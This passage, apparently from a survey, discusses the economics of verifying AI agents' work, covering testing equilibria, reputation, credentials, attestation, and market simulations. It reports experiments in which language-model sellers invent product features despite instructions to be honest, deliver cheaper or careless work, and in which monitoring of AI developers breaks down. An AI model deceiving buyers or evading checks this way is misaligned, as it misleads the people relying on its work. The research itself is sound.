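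If testing costs more than the buyer could lose by paying full price for the worst version, the buyer never tests and the seller always delivers the worst version. Cheap, accurate tests help, but they do not end cheating. If the buyer always tested, the seller would stay honest and the tests would never find anything, so the buyer would have a reason to stop paying for them, but the seller could then cheat. In equilibrium, the seller cheats some of the time and the buyer tests some of the time.

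With a perfectly accurate test, the formulas are short:

chance of cheating = cost of a test ÷ (price − value of the bad version)

chance of testing = (cost of the good version − cost of the bad version) ÷ (price − cost of the bad version)

Li and colleagues assume that a seller bears no cost when the buyer rejects its work. Suppose the firm in the contract example pays $11 for a careful review and can check it for $0.90. The seller then cheats 10 per cent of the time and the firm checks 80 per cent of the time. If a check cost $0.09, the seller would cheat 1 per cent of the time, but the firm would still check 80 per cent of the time, because that rate depends on how much the seller saves by cheating.

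This suspicion costs honest sellers money too. A careful review is worth $14, but when a check costs $0.90, the firm stops ordering if the seller charges more than about $13.02. If a check costs more than about $2.90, no price covers the careful seller's costs and still leaves the firm willing to order. A careful seller therefore has a reason to make its work easy to check, and attaching a proof is one way to do it.

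A cheap test does not always get the buyer a better model. In an example that Li and colleagues call a trading trap, a poor model is worth 11 to the buyer and costs 9, an excellent one is worth 1,000 and costs 10, and a test costs almost nothing. The buyer still orders the poor model. If it ordered the excellent one, the seller would deliver the poor one, knowing that the buyer would accept it even after a test, because paying 10 for something worth 11 is better than getting nothing. The trap exists because the buyer can only accept the delivered model or walk away. If a contract entitled the buyer to the model it ordered or to compensation, it could use the test result to claim one or the other.

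### Repeat business as a substitute for proof

A seller may also do careful work because it wants the customer to come back. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models agents that buy answers from AI companies and resell them to users. Each agent can check the answers before passing them on, but users don't see the checking or any proof of it. They see only whether an answer turns out to be false, and they leave for good if it does.

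Checking reduces the error rate from h₀ to h = h₀ × exp(−βe), where e is the effort spent and β is how well it works. An agent that skips the checks saves their cost today and runs a higher risk of losing the customer. That risk matters only if the customer is worth keeping, so the price has to include a profit on every sale. The lowest price at which the agent will do the checking is

price = model fee + checking cost × (1 + R), where R = [1 − δ(1 − h)] ÷ [δ(h₀ − h)]

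Here δ is the weight the agent gives to next period's earnings compared with today's. If δ is zero, as in a one-off sale, no price will induce any checking.

In Iyidogan and Ozkes's example, the model costs 5 cents a call (reading their units as dollars) and is wrong 20 per cent of the time. With e = 1 and δ = 0.95, checking costs 12.5 cents and cuts the error rate to about 10 per cent. The price has to be about 36 cents, including the 19 cents of profit needed to keep the agent honest. If δ were 0.75, the profit would have to be 54 cents.

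An agent that could prove it had done the checks would not need this 19 cents of extra profit, so it could undercut an agent that relies on its reputation as long as the proof cost less than 19 cents. The signed record in the contract example is evidence of this kind, provided that the comparison program is worth running.

As the share of demanding users in the model grows, agents put more effort into checking and the price rises. Demanding users gain 3 from a correct answer and lose 10 from a false one, while other users gain 1 and lose 1.5. In the example, agents use the cheap AI model and check its answers heavily as long as fewer than about 26 per cent of users are demanding. Above that share, they switch to an AI model that costs 30 cents a call and is wrong 13 per cent of the time. Iyidogan and Ozkes therefore expect law and medicine to get more thorough checking without any rule requiring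 it.

They assume, however, that each agent offers everyone the same contract. An agent that could sell two grades of service would probably sell careful answers to demanding users and cheaper, less reliable ones to everyone else. Users in the model also notice every false answer at once, whereas the firm in the contract example may not find a mistake for years. If users noticed only a quarter of false answers, an agent would need a profit of about 38 cents instead of 19, by the same reasoning. Relying on reputation therefore requires the most profit where mistakes stay hidden, which is where a proof can best compete.

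Reputation can also support a credential. An agent caught overclaiming loses future earnings, which Mittal counts as part of c. With δ at 0.95 and a 5 per cent chance of detection in each period, the loss is about $0.35 by his approximation, more than the $0.27 needed in the earlier example. But this works only if the agent has to keep the same identity. Xie points out that if a seller can start again under a new name, the penalty can never exceed the cost of doing so. For deposits, *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that a penalty large enough to deter a single act of cheating may not deter repeated cheating, because each fine shrinks the deposit while the saving from cheating stays the same.

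### What rivals do

A seller's gain from offering proof also depends on whether its competitors offer it. Xie gives a simple test for two sellers. Let K be what a seller spends to adopt attestation over some period, m its profit on each extra sale, and ΔD the number of sales that adoption adds. ΔD can depend on whether the rival has attestation.

As an invented example, suppose K is $8,000 a month and m is $0.20. If the rival has no attestation, adopting it brings the seller 30,000 extra tasks a month, worth $6,000, so the seller doesn't adopt. If the rival has it, adopting saves 50,000 tasks a month that the seller would otherwise lose, worth $10,000, so the seller adopts. The market therefore has two stable outcomes: either both sellers attest or neither does. In both cases, neither seller gains by switching alone.

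This happens when attestation is worth more to a seller whose rival already has it, which is plausible. Once one seller provides signed records, buyers may install software to check them and start asking every seller for them. Buyers may also begin to wonder why a seller has none, which they had no reason to do when no seller had any.

One seller's adoption can also reduce what a second seller gains by adopting. If only a small group of buyers cares about proof, the first seller to offer it takes the whole group, and a second would get only a share. With the two figures swapped, adopting alone brings in 50,000 tasks and adopting second brings in 30,000, so one seller attests and the other does not. Xie presents these as conditions on each seller's best response, and does not claim that competition increases verification in general.

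Buyers may therefore value proof even when no seller attests, and sellers may not benefit even when they all do. If attestation only moved customers from one seller to the other, then once both had adopted it, each would have its old customers back and be $8,000 a month worse off. Sellers would gain only if the proofs brought in new business or supported a higher price.

### Whether faking really costs more

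Mittal's result depends on c, the extra cost of faking competence, which AI may be reducing. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models people who use AI to demonstrate their ability, for example in a job application. The AI saves weaker applicants more effort than it saves stronger ones, so the difference in effort that made a good application convincing shrinks.

Suppose AI help lowers a bad agent's cost in the test example from 4 cents a question to 1.5 cents, while a good agent still pays 1 cent. The test now needs 25 questions to keep bad agents away, so a good agent spends $0.25 and keeps $0.67. The test still separates good agents from bad, but if half the agents are good, each good agent would have earned about $0.74 with no test. Good agents take it only because callers would assume they were bad if they didn't. Vaccari proves a related result, that AI help can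 leave society worse off even when signals still reveal everyone's ability, because people have to produce so much more to stand out.

Evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial, makes good and bad applicants somewhat easier to tell apart again. The closest equivalent for agents is a private test whose questions the seller has never seen. Vaccari finds that more of this evidence can stop good and bad applicants from all looking alike, but some bad applicants can still pass as good. In some cases, more evidence reduces what employers learn, because the company selling the AI help responds by serving weaker applicants instead of stronger ones.

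For a cryptographic proof, c depends on the proposition being proved. A seller that runs a cheaper model than it advertises would face an enormous cost to fake a proof that the named model ran, since nobody can realistically forge one. But a seller that runs the named model with careless prompts can produce a genuine proof at the same cost as a careful seller. The proof therefore has a c of zero as a sign that the agent reads indemnification clauses correctly, and stronger cryptography would not change that.

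Xie describes a case in which proof can separate sellers even though it costs them all the same amount. The proof binds a seller to a restrained rule, and restraint is worth more to a seller that expects to keep its customers for years. If the commitment costs $20, a seller that gains $30 from it will adopt it and one that gains only $10 will not. If the cost fell to $5, both would adopt it, and buyers could no longer tell which seller planned to stay. Buyers would lose less than if everyone could pass a competence test, because both sellers would have to follow the rule. A proof that restricts what the agent can do therefore remains useful when it is cheap, unlike a signal that works only by being costly.

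### Whether buyers respond to the proof

Mittal assumes that callers reward the credential and treat an agent without one as bad. Suppose instead that only some callers check for it, and the rest pay the average either way. If half of callers check, the credential earns a good agent half of $0.37, or about $0.19, which still covers its $0.10 cost. If a quarter check, it earns about $0.09, and good agents stop buying it. Below about 27 per cent, even the callers who check find no credentials.

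In economic theory, if buyers can check quality and disclosure is free, the best seller discloses to avoid being taken for average. That lowers the average quality of the sellers who stay silent, so the next best discloses too, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain from disclosing. Buyers can then treat silence as a sign of poor quality. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of markets for AI systems, notes that this process often stops partway because sellers disclose selectively, obscure bad news or make their products harder to compare. An AI company can publish only the benchmarks it does well on, and a buyer who sees several good scores may not think to ask what is missing.

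Software buyers could easily check a signature, but they also have to draw the right conclusion from it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports experiments in which language models acting as buyers did not infer sellers' incentives from prices, as the theory assumes they would, and gained little from verifiability.

### Whether the proof covers what buyers fear

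Evidence is worth paying for only if it could change what the buyer does. Xie distinguishes two kinds. Signal evidence shows what information the seller's agent had, such as its estimate of what a job is worth to the buyer. Execution evidence shows that the agent followed the rule it had committed to.

Suppose a buyer thinks a job is equally likely to be worth $60 or $100, and the seller's agent knows which. The buyer expects $80 of value, so it refuses a price of $90. With signal evidence, it would buy in the half of cases where the job is worth $100 and gain $10 each time, so the evidence is worth $5 to it on average. At a price of $50, it would buy regardless of the evidence, so the evidence is worth nothing to it. Execution evidence would not help at either price, though it would help a buyer who was ready to pay but suspected that the seller had broken a promise about how it set the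 price.

A signed record that the comparison program ran on a contract is of little use if the agent was reading last year's version, so a buyer may also need proof that it had the right one. When only the two together would settle the buyer's decision, either alone can be worth nothing, and a seller that offers just one may wrongly conclude that buyers don't care about proof.

The $0.30 proof in this section's opening example paid for itself because it prevented three-quarters of failures. A cheaper proof may prevent far fewer. Suppose one failure in ten happens because the seller has secretly switched to a weaker model. A proof of which model ran would deter the switch and cut the failure rate from 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent, saving 8 cents a task. Solberg measured the cost of a full cryptographic proof of 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. At that price, a buyer would want the proof only if φ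 were at least 0.8. Even a buyer who bore the whole loss would gain a net 1.6 cents a task, compared with 30 cents from the more expensive proof.

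## How do you simulate a market of verified and unverified agents?

The break-even rule describes one buyer making one choice, so it does not show how fast a better agent spreads, whether it can grow from a small market share, or what happens once buyers and sellers react to one another. Researchers study these questions with agent-based simulations, computer models in which fixed rules or language models make the decisions of many buyers and sellers. The designers used test credentials, deposits, ratings or costly monitoring instead of cryptographic proofs, or left out verification altogether.

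### What the designer has to decide

A designer first decides what sellers can change about themselves. If half are verified and must stay so, the simulation can show who wins customers but not whether competition makes sellers careless. In Mittal's simulation, each seller chooses what to advertise and whether to pay for reliability, at a cost that varies by seller. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also let sellers attach a warrant, a deposit that a buyer can claim if the product is worse than advertised. Capacity also matters because software can take on many jobs at once. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025) found that the best-rated sellers won a disproportionate share of a simulated job market when each seller could do more work at a time.

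The designer next decides what buyers see. In Lei and colleagues' market, buyers see the price, the advertised quality, the seller's past ratings and any warrant, but they learn the true quality only after paying. Ratings appear after a delay, so every seller looks equally trustworthy in the first rounds.

The rule by which buyers choose can settle the result before the simulation starts. Apart from some random noise, Chiu and colleagues score each bid as

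score = reputation^0.6 × (budget ÷ price)^0.4

Suppose the verified agent, at $1.30, and the unverified agent, at $1.00, have reputations equal to their success rates, 99.5 and 98 per cent. The verified agent then scores about 9 per cent lower and will usually lose, even though it saves 30 cents a task for a buyer who bears the whole loss from a failure. The formula leaves out the $40 that a failure costs. The verified agent would score higher only if the exponent on price fell from 0.4 to about 0.05 and the exponent on reputation rose by the same amount.

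The designer also sets how much a failure costs and who bears that cost. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft simulation of customers ordering from restaurants and contractors, counts an order as either a complete success, worth twice the average price, or worthless. By that rule, a failure on a $1.00 task would cost the buyer about $2. Cutting the failure rate from 2 to 0.5 per cent would then save an average of 3 cents per task, so no buyer would pay 30 cents for the improvement.

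In Lei and colleagues' market, a cheating seller with a warrant bears part of the cost:

profit = price for the advertised quality − cost of the true quality − deposit, if a challenge succeeds

The contract review sells for $12, and it costs the seller $9 to do carefully or $1 to do carelessly. With an assumed deposit of $15, an honest seller earns $3. A cheat earns $11 if the buyer does nothing and loses $4 if the buyer challenges, so cheating earns less than honest work once buyers challenge more than 53 per cent of careless reviews.

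The simulation also needs rules for how sellers enter, adapt and leave. Mittal's sellers switch to whatever would earn them the most under current conditions. In evolutionary games, sellers copy more successful rivals. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) replaces bankrupt agents with altered copies of profitable ones. New sellers also need a starting reputation, which Chiu and colleagues base on the community's average. This gives newcomers a fair chance, but it could also let a failed seller return under another name and start level with everyone else.

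Finally, the designer chooses what to measure. Uptake alone does not show whether buyers gain, so a good simulation also records reliability received, which is how often the work is right, and welfare, which is the total gain after all costs and losses. Bansal and colleagues compare customers' total gain with the highest total the market could have produced. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) measures concentration by squaring each seller's percentage share and adding the results, so ten equal sellers score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000.

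### A minimal model

The $1.00 and $1.30 agents are enough for a small working model. Let x be the verified agent's share of tasks. Its odds are x ÷ (1 − x), so a 10 per cent share means odds of 1 to 9. The advantage to a buyer of choosing the verified agent is

a = φ × 0.60 − 0.30

Each round, the natural logarithm of the odds changes by a:

new log-odds = old log-odds + a

Under this rule, a growing share rises slowly at first because buyers rarely meet a satisfied user. It rises fastest around one half, then slows again when few buyers are left to convert.

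The verified agent starts with a 10 per cent share. If buyers bear the whole loss, a is 0.30 and the agent's odds grow by 35 per cent a round, so its share reaches 48 per cent after seven rounds and passes half in the eighth. If φ is 0.4, a is −0.06 and the share falls to just under 6 per cent after ten rounds.

A sweep repeats the calculation for many values of φ and of k, the verification cost per task. The formula becomes a = φ × 0.60 − k. Here is the verified agent's share after 20 rounds:

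| Buyer's share of the loss (φ) | k = $0.10 | k = $0.30 | k = $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 23% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 99% | 69% | 4% |
| 1 | more than 99.9% | 98% | 45% |

The line between growth and decline is k = 0.60φ, which is the same as the break-even rule. The sweep also shows how fast market share changes, which is very slowly near the line. With an advantage of one cent, the verified agent would take 220 rounds to grow from 10 to 50 per cent of the market, so a researcher who stopped after 25 rounds might report that proof makes no difference. The speed also depends on how strongly buyers respond to a dollar of advantage, which is an assumption of the model. If they responded half as strongly, every change would take twice as long, but the line would not move.

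Uptake of the verified agent can fall even when this lowers welfare. At φ = 0.4 and k = $0.30, the verified agent's share falls from 10 to 6 per cent even though its full cost is 30 cents lower. The average full cost of a task then rises from $1.77 to about $1.78.

In this model, the verified agents' advantage, a, is the same at every market share, so one kind of agent eventually takes the whole market unless a is exactly zero. In real markets, the advantage may depend on the verified share, x. If buyers install checking software only as signed records become common, a might be −0.10 + 0.40x. Verified agents then die out from a starting share of 10 per cent but take over from 30 per cent, because the tipping point is 25 per cent. A simulation with a single starting share would miss this tipping point. If instead the keenest buyers switch first and the rest care less, a might be 0.10 − 0.20x,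 and the market then settles at an even split.

### Rule-following sellers

The minimal model uses the simplest kind of design, in which everyone follows rules that the designer wrote. Such models run quickly, so a researcher can repeat them thousands of times and trace a result to one rule. Mittal ran his with 24 random seeds, each producing a different series of chance events, and varied the cost of faking a credential relative to the gain. The market changed state at the point his theory predicted. He says the simulation illustrates his proofs but doesn't test them, since he chose the sellers' reliabilities and assumed that somebody could always tell right answers from wrong ones.

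Rules are also useful for testing the market simulation itself. Before adding language models to their job market, Chiu and colleagues filled it with 100 sellers that acted at random. Over 20 runs, unemployment and unfilled vacancies moved in opposite directions, as they do in real economies. Increasing the number of job types from one to 64 lowered the Gini coefficient, which is zero when every seller gets the same amount, from 0.70 to 0.24, because sellers could build reputations in separate niches. A verified agent might likewise keep a specialised part of a market that it could not win as a whole.

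The random sellers reproduced a known pattern, which is evidence that the model matches jobs and workers sensibly, but it doesn't show how AI agents behave. A rule-following seller can only exploit loopholes that its designer wrote into its rules.

### Evolutionary games: *Trust or Check?*

In an evolutionary game, each strategy's payoff depends on what everyone else is doing, and strategies that earn more than average spread by imitation. With two strategies and a constant advantage, this reduces to the log-odds rule above. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the users and developers of AI, with monitoring as a stand-in for verification. Each check reduces the user's payoff by ε and reveals whether the developer's product was safe.

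Making a safe product costs the developer an extra 0.5. An unsafe one avoids that cost but incurs a penalty, v. A user can always adopt the product without checking, never adopt it, or check every round and stop using it if it proves unsafe. In two further strategies, the user starts by checking every round. In one, the user checks only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds in a row. In the other, the user gives up on the product after three unsafe rounds, then checks a quarter of the time to see whether the developer has improved.

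With the values that Bashir and colleagues use, ten rounds per pairing and a penalty of 0.1, the payoffs per round are:

| User's strategy | User, if the product is safe | User, if it is unsafe | Developer, if safe | Developer, if unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Check every round | 4 − ε | −0.08 − ε | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Relax after three safe rounds | 4 − 0.475ε | −0.08 − ε | 3.5 | 0.39 |
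| Give up after three unsafe rounds | 4 − ε | −0.08 − 0.475ε | 3.5 | 0.39 |

A developer gains 0.4 by selling an unsafe product to a user who never checks, but loses 3.11 if the user does check. If everyone adopts at first, a developer benefits from cheating only when more than about 89 per cent of users never check. A small minority of checkers is therefore enough to protect everyone else, but checkers get lower payoffs than the users they protect, so people stop checking until too few checkers remain and developers start to cheat.

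Bashir and colleagues ran this process from an equal mix of strategies. When monitoring costs were low, developers settled on safe products. At ε = 0.5, the market cycled as users monitored less, developers switched to unsafe products, users resumed monitoring, and developers returned to safe products. At ε = 1, users first adopted without monitoring, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

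Across all parameter values, the analysis yields three simple long-run outcomes. In the first, users abandon an unsafe product. In the second, they keep using an unsafe product, which can happen if it still benefits them somewhat and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. In the third, developers make safe products that everyone adopts, which is stable when the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. A penalty above 0.5 makes safety more profitable for developers even when no user checks. With smaller penalties, the outcome depends on whether the cost of checking is low enough for enough users to keep doing it.

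Even with the same payoffs, the point of collapse also depends on how people learn. Bashir and colleagues replaced imitation with trial-and-error learning by 100 users and 100 developers, and averaged the results of 50 simulations. Safe development now survived at ε = 1 and died out at ε = 2. When learners tried random strategies 10 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, 56 per cent of developers were still safe at ε = 2, because these random trials kept some checkers in the market. When learners adapted faster and experimented less, safe development died out at ε = 1.

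The most useful result for verifiable agents is that developers stayed honest when the monitoring cost ε was close to zero. ε could fall that low if sellers attach proofs and buyers' software checks them automatically. But the model has no rival developers, as Bashir and colleagues acknowledge, so it measures whether people use AI at all, not whether they prefer a verified agent to a cheaper one. It also assumes that a check always reveals the truth and that authorities penalise every unsafe product a user adopts.

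### Language models as buyers and sellers

Language models can do things no designer wrote into the rules. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told AI merchants to be honest and then put them under competitive pressure. The merchants still invented product features in 63 to 80 per cent of listings, depending on the model.

*Magentic Marketplace* gives each customer and each business its own language model agent. The agents can search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. In the larger version, 100 customers look for particular items and amenities among 300 businesses. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times and compared the agents with simple rules, such as buying from the cheapest business with the right menu, and with the best possible set of purchases.

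When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. But as the number of search results grew from three to 100, customers' gains on restaurant orders fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

Two of the experiments are relevant to proof. In one, some businesses added false credentials to their descriptions, such as a listing in the Michelin restaurant guide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two small open models sent more money to those businesses. If a buyer's agent believes unverified claims, a seller gains little by offering a genuine credential. In the other experiment, customers' agents received several offers in turn and chose the first one 60 to 100 per cent of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate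 that answering first gave a seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A verified seller could therefore lose the order if attaching a proof delayed its offer, however good the proof was.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose better. The markets were also static, in that nobody learned from a bad purchase and no business closed. The platform can therefore show how a buyer's agent chooses at one point in time, but not how adoption changes.

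Marketplace Evaluation, the framework of Kim and colleagues, adds change over time but simplifies the buyers. In their main experiment, ten simulated users repeatedly chose among language models that answered factual questions. Each user favoured models that had answered correctly before but occasionally tried others. Six models competed for 100 steps, then a seventh joined for another 100.

Qwen3, the strongest model on the same questions, took 36 per cent of the traffic when it joined late, compared with 57.8 per cent over the same later period when it had been there from the start. Its late entry raised the concentration score from 1,941 to 2,430. DeepSeek V3.2, a middling model, entered a market that Qwen3 already dominated and took 12 per cent, slightly less than the 13.2 per cent expected from its test score. These illustrative results come from ten users, with no reported spread across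 repeated runs, so the exact gaps mean little. They do suggest that a comparison should give verified and unverified agents the same starting date, or vary the dates deliberately.

A researcher could test verification in the framework with little change. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring each purchase as quality minus weighted penalties for cost and delay, and the researcher could add k to those penalties. But users in the published experiment learn at once whether an answer was right, so they would learn nothing more from a proof. The researcher would have to hide some errors from them, as the firm's contracts do for years.

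Instructions to the models can matter as much as market rules. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) simulates a market for credence goods, services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. Sellers became more honest only when their instructions explicitly included concern for others. Comparing agents with people offers some check on these simulations. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, AI agents played the same market game that people played in an experiment published in 2011. The agents generally took part more often than the people did, but their trade was much more concentrated on a few sellers.

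### Assumptions that decide the answer

The minimal model assumes the proof is sound, meaning it actually prevents three-quarters of failures. For a buyer who bears the whole loss, a would fall from 0.30 to 0.10 if the proof prevented only half of failures, and to −0.10 if it prevented only a quarter. Weaker proofs therefore reduce uptake, but only after buyers discover the weakness. Until then, uptake stays high and reliability falls.

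Lasting identities increase the uptake of credentials but should reduce the uptake of proofs attached to each task. Xie lists easily obtained new names, model updates and fake feedback from invented accounts among the things that break the link between a seller and its past. If sellers can escape their records, they can overclaim with less risk, so uptake of credentials falls. Uptake of per-task proofs should rise because buyers can no longer rely on reputation. Xie expects verification to spread first where dealings are frequent and valuable.

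If failures are hard to see, buyers who learn from experience will underestimate them. A buyer who notices half of them has a φ of at most 0.5, and the verified agent's advantage disappears. Ratings also become less reliable. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, and their settings imply that a misled buyer is about 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with the lowest reputation as about one with the highest. Hidden failures therefore reduce uptake of verified agents among buyers who don't know about them, but increase it among those who do, because ratings are a poorer substitute for proof. Buyers who could spot every error before it did harm would not need a proof.

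Inattentive buyers limit how widely the verified agent is adopted. Suppose half of buyers bear the whole loss and consider the proof, while the other half compare only prices. If the verified agent starts with 10 per cent of each group, after 20 rounds it has 98 per cent of the attentive buyers and almost none of the rest. Its overall share levels off at about half, however good the proof is.

The model also fixes the verification cost at $0.30 a task. If verification gets cheaper over time, uptake rises. If part of the cost is set-up that sellers spread over their sales, the cost per task falls as the verified share grows. For example, if the cost is k = 0.20 + 0.01 ÷ x, where x is the verified share, it is $0.40 at a 5 per cent share, $0.30 at 10 per cent and $0.22 at 50 per cent. With φ at 0.5, verified agents take over if their starting share is above 10 per cent and disappear if it is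 below.

Liability decides who pays the $40. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when firms face almost no liability for unverified failures, their spending on verification falls to the minimum feasible, so less liability means less uptake. Seller liability affects uptake through the price. At φ = 0.4, if the law makes sellers pay the other 60 per cent of losses and they pass this on, the unverified task costs $1.48 and the verified one $1.42. Adding the buyer's own expected losses of $0.32 and $0.08 brings the totals to $1.80 and $1.50, so a rises from −0.06 to 0.30, the same as if the buyer had borne all the losses.

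### Checks on the results

A simulation needs a control in which better agents have no advantage. Pilgrim and colleagues ran one alongside their markets, removing two of 20 agents at random each round and replacing them with altered copies of others. Average accuracy on arithmetic problems still rose from 38 to 67 per cent in 25 rounds. The rise could have been due to chance, since there were only ten runs, or the copying process may have favoured more thorough instructions. Without the control, a reader might have attributed all the improvement in the market that rewarded accuracy to competition.

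Chance is also a reason to run many seeds. If two of 20 sellers are verified and sellers copy one another at random, verified sellers will eventually take over the market one time in ten. In three runs, there is a 27 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates 300 firms buying from four AI vendors, and runs each seed with and without an insurance market. This pairing is a good design because it removes some of the noise, but there are only three pairs. Adding agents to each run is no substitute for more runs. Pilgrim and colleagues treat each run as a single observation because the agents within it descend from one another and behave alike.

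The study should also vary costs, liability, starting shares and learning speeds and report how the results change, since any of these can reverse the outcome. If language models make the decisions, the study should test more than one. Lei and colleagues used GPT-4o for both buyers and sellers, and warn that the choice of model can bias results. Bansal and colleagues found that most leading models chose about equally among three identical businesses in a list, while the small Qwen3-4B picked the third 57 to 67 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues also propose slowing one seller down to see whether it loses customers, and comparing simulated rankings with real market shares.

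It is hardest to check whether the designer built the answer into the payoffs. A researcher can write down what the payoffs imply before running the simulation, and count only the other results as findings. In the minimal model, the sign of a determines the winner, so a run adds only the timing. The payoffs in *Trust or Check?* give the 89 per cent threshold directly, but only a simulation showed how far faster learning would lower the monitoring cost at which safe development collapses. The prices and values that Bansal and colleagues chose did not imply that customers' agents would take the first offer they received.

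## Do verified agents win in simulated markets?

No published simulation appears to compare proof-carrying agents with unverified ones, so the evidence comes from studies of simpler substitutes. In Mittal's study, sellers can obtain a test credential. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Alexander Erlei) and *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Lukas Meub) let buyers see which service they received. Lei and colleagues let sellers back their claims with a deposit, and *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) gives buyers only the sellers' ratings.

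Only Mittal's market lets buyers move work from unverified sellers to verified ones, so it is the only one that measures uptake. In that market, verified sellers win almost all the work. The other experiments, which use language models as buyers and sellers, measure whether a whole market works better when buyers have some evidence or protection. The results vary widely with the kind of evidence and how the models use it.

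### A market where callers act on credentials

At the start of Mittal's simulation, half of the sellers have already paid to become reliable. They get 92 per cent of tasks right, while the others get 55 per cent. In every round, each seller decides again whether to pay and what to advertise.

When advertising is free and nobody checks it, the market collapses within a few rounds. Almost no seller keeps paying for reliability, and callers get a right answer only 55 per cent of the time. In the other version, sellers can earn a credential, and faking it costs an unreliable seller 1.5 times the overclaim gain, g. About 58 per cent of sellers then invest in reliability, and callers get a right answer close to 92 per cent of the time.

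Those two figures seem inconsistent, because 42 per cent of the sellers still get barely half their tasks right. A caller who picked sellers at random would get a right answer about 76 per cent of the time. The higher figure makes sense only if callers send nearly all their work to sellers with credentials. Verified sellers therefore have an uptake close to 100 per cent, although they make up little more than half of the sellers.

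Mittal also varied c, the extra cost of faking the credential. When c is below g, most sellers overclaim and callers get a right answer about 65 per cent of the time. Once c passes g, overclaiming almost disappears and that figure rises to 92 per cent. The change is sharp because every unreliable seller faces the same c and g, so they all stop faking at the same point. If some sellers could fake a credential more cheaply than others, reliability would rise gradually as c increased.

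In Mittal's theory, faking stops being profitable when c exceeds g − c_H, where c_H is what a good agent pays for the credential. The switch in the simulation occurs at g itself, which implies that c_H is close to zero. The simulation therefore shows what happens when faking is expensive and honest proof is nearly free, which is the most favourable case for verification.

The gap between the two markets widens when agents hire other agents. In a chain of five agents from the unchecked market, the final answer is right 5 per cent of the time. With credentials, and a check at each step that catches half of the remaining errors, it is right more than 80 per cent of the time. The credentials account for most of that improvement. Without the checks at each step, five agents that are each right 92 per cent of the time would produce a right answer about 66 per cent of the time.

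The program does not test Mittal's theorems, because it makes the same assumptions: callers pay more to sellers they believe are reliable, a credential changes what callers believe, and sellers do whatever pays best. Even the 58 per cent follows from the inputs, because it is almost exactly the share of sellers to whom Mittal gave an investment cost below g − c_H. If real callers ignored credentials, the program would still produce the 92 per cent.

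An equilibrium theorem describes where a market can settle, but doesn't show that sellers who look only one step ahead will get there from a half-reliable start. In Mittal's simulation they did, and the unchecked market failed within a few rounds. Testing whether callers behave as the theorems assume requires letting them make their own choices.

### Buyers who can see which service they received

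Erlei's experiments simulate markets for credence goods, such as repairs. Each market has four sellers and four buyers, all played by the same language model. A buyer has either a serious problem or a minor one, with equal probability, and does not know which. The full service costs the seller 6 and fixes both kinds of problem. The basic service costs 2 and fixes only a minor one. A fixed problem is worth 10 to the buyer, who can also stay out of the market and keep 1.6. Each seller posts a price for each service, diagnoses the problem, and then decides what to deliver and what to charge.

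Verifiability in these experiments means the buyer can see which service the seller delivered. This prevents overcharging, where the seller delivers the basic service and bills for the full one, but not undertreatment, where a buyer with a serious problem gets the basic service and pays the basic price. Likewise, the signed record in the contract example does not show whether the contract needed a more careful program.

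In theory, verifiability is still enough to keep sellers honest, because a buyer can work out from the prices what the seller will do. A seller that charges 3 for the basic service and 7 for the full one earns 1 either way, so it has no reason to deliver the wrong one. A seller that charges 4 and 7 earns 2 on the basic service and 1 on the full one, so a buyer should expect the basic service every time. If buyers reason like this, they choose sellers with equal markups, and competition pushes prices down to 3 and 7. Each buyer then gains 5 on average. Without verifiability, buyers expect the basic service at the full price, and they can expect to gain at most 2.

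Language models did not behave like this. Erlei ran 40 one-shot markets in each condition with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, varying the market's rules and the sellers' instructions. Erlei gave sellers no objective, or told them to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness, or to maximise the joint payoff of seller and buyer. Without liability, no buyer bought anything, with or without verifiability. Buyers bought nothing even from the sellers told to maximise the joint payoff, who under verifiability set equal markups and always delivered the right service. When the rules made sellers liable, so that they had to fix the problem, every buyer bought.

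Erlei and Meub repeated the experiment with GPT-5.1, running 50 one-shot markets in each condition. Some of these markets did trade. The average prices under verifiability, rounded to whole numbers, show what the buyers were responding to:

| Seller's instructions | Price of basic and full service | Profit on basic and full service | Buyers who bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise joint payoff | 2 and 3 | 0 and −3 | All |
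| None | 4 and 7 | 2 and 1 | All |
| Maximise own payoff | 5 and 9 | 3 and 3 | None |
| Care only about fairness | 6 and 8 | 4 and 2 | None |

Buyers bought when prices were low and stayed out when they were high, whatever the markups implied. They all chose the sellers with no instructions, whose prices gave those sellers a reason to undertreat. A buyer paying 4, with only half of problems fixed, could expect to gain 1, less than the 1.6 from staying out. Only the sellers told to maximise their own payoff offered equal markups, and no buyer chose them.

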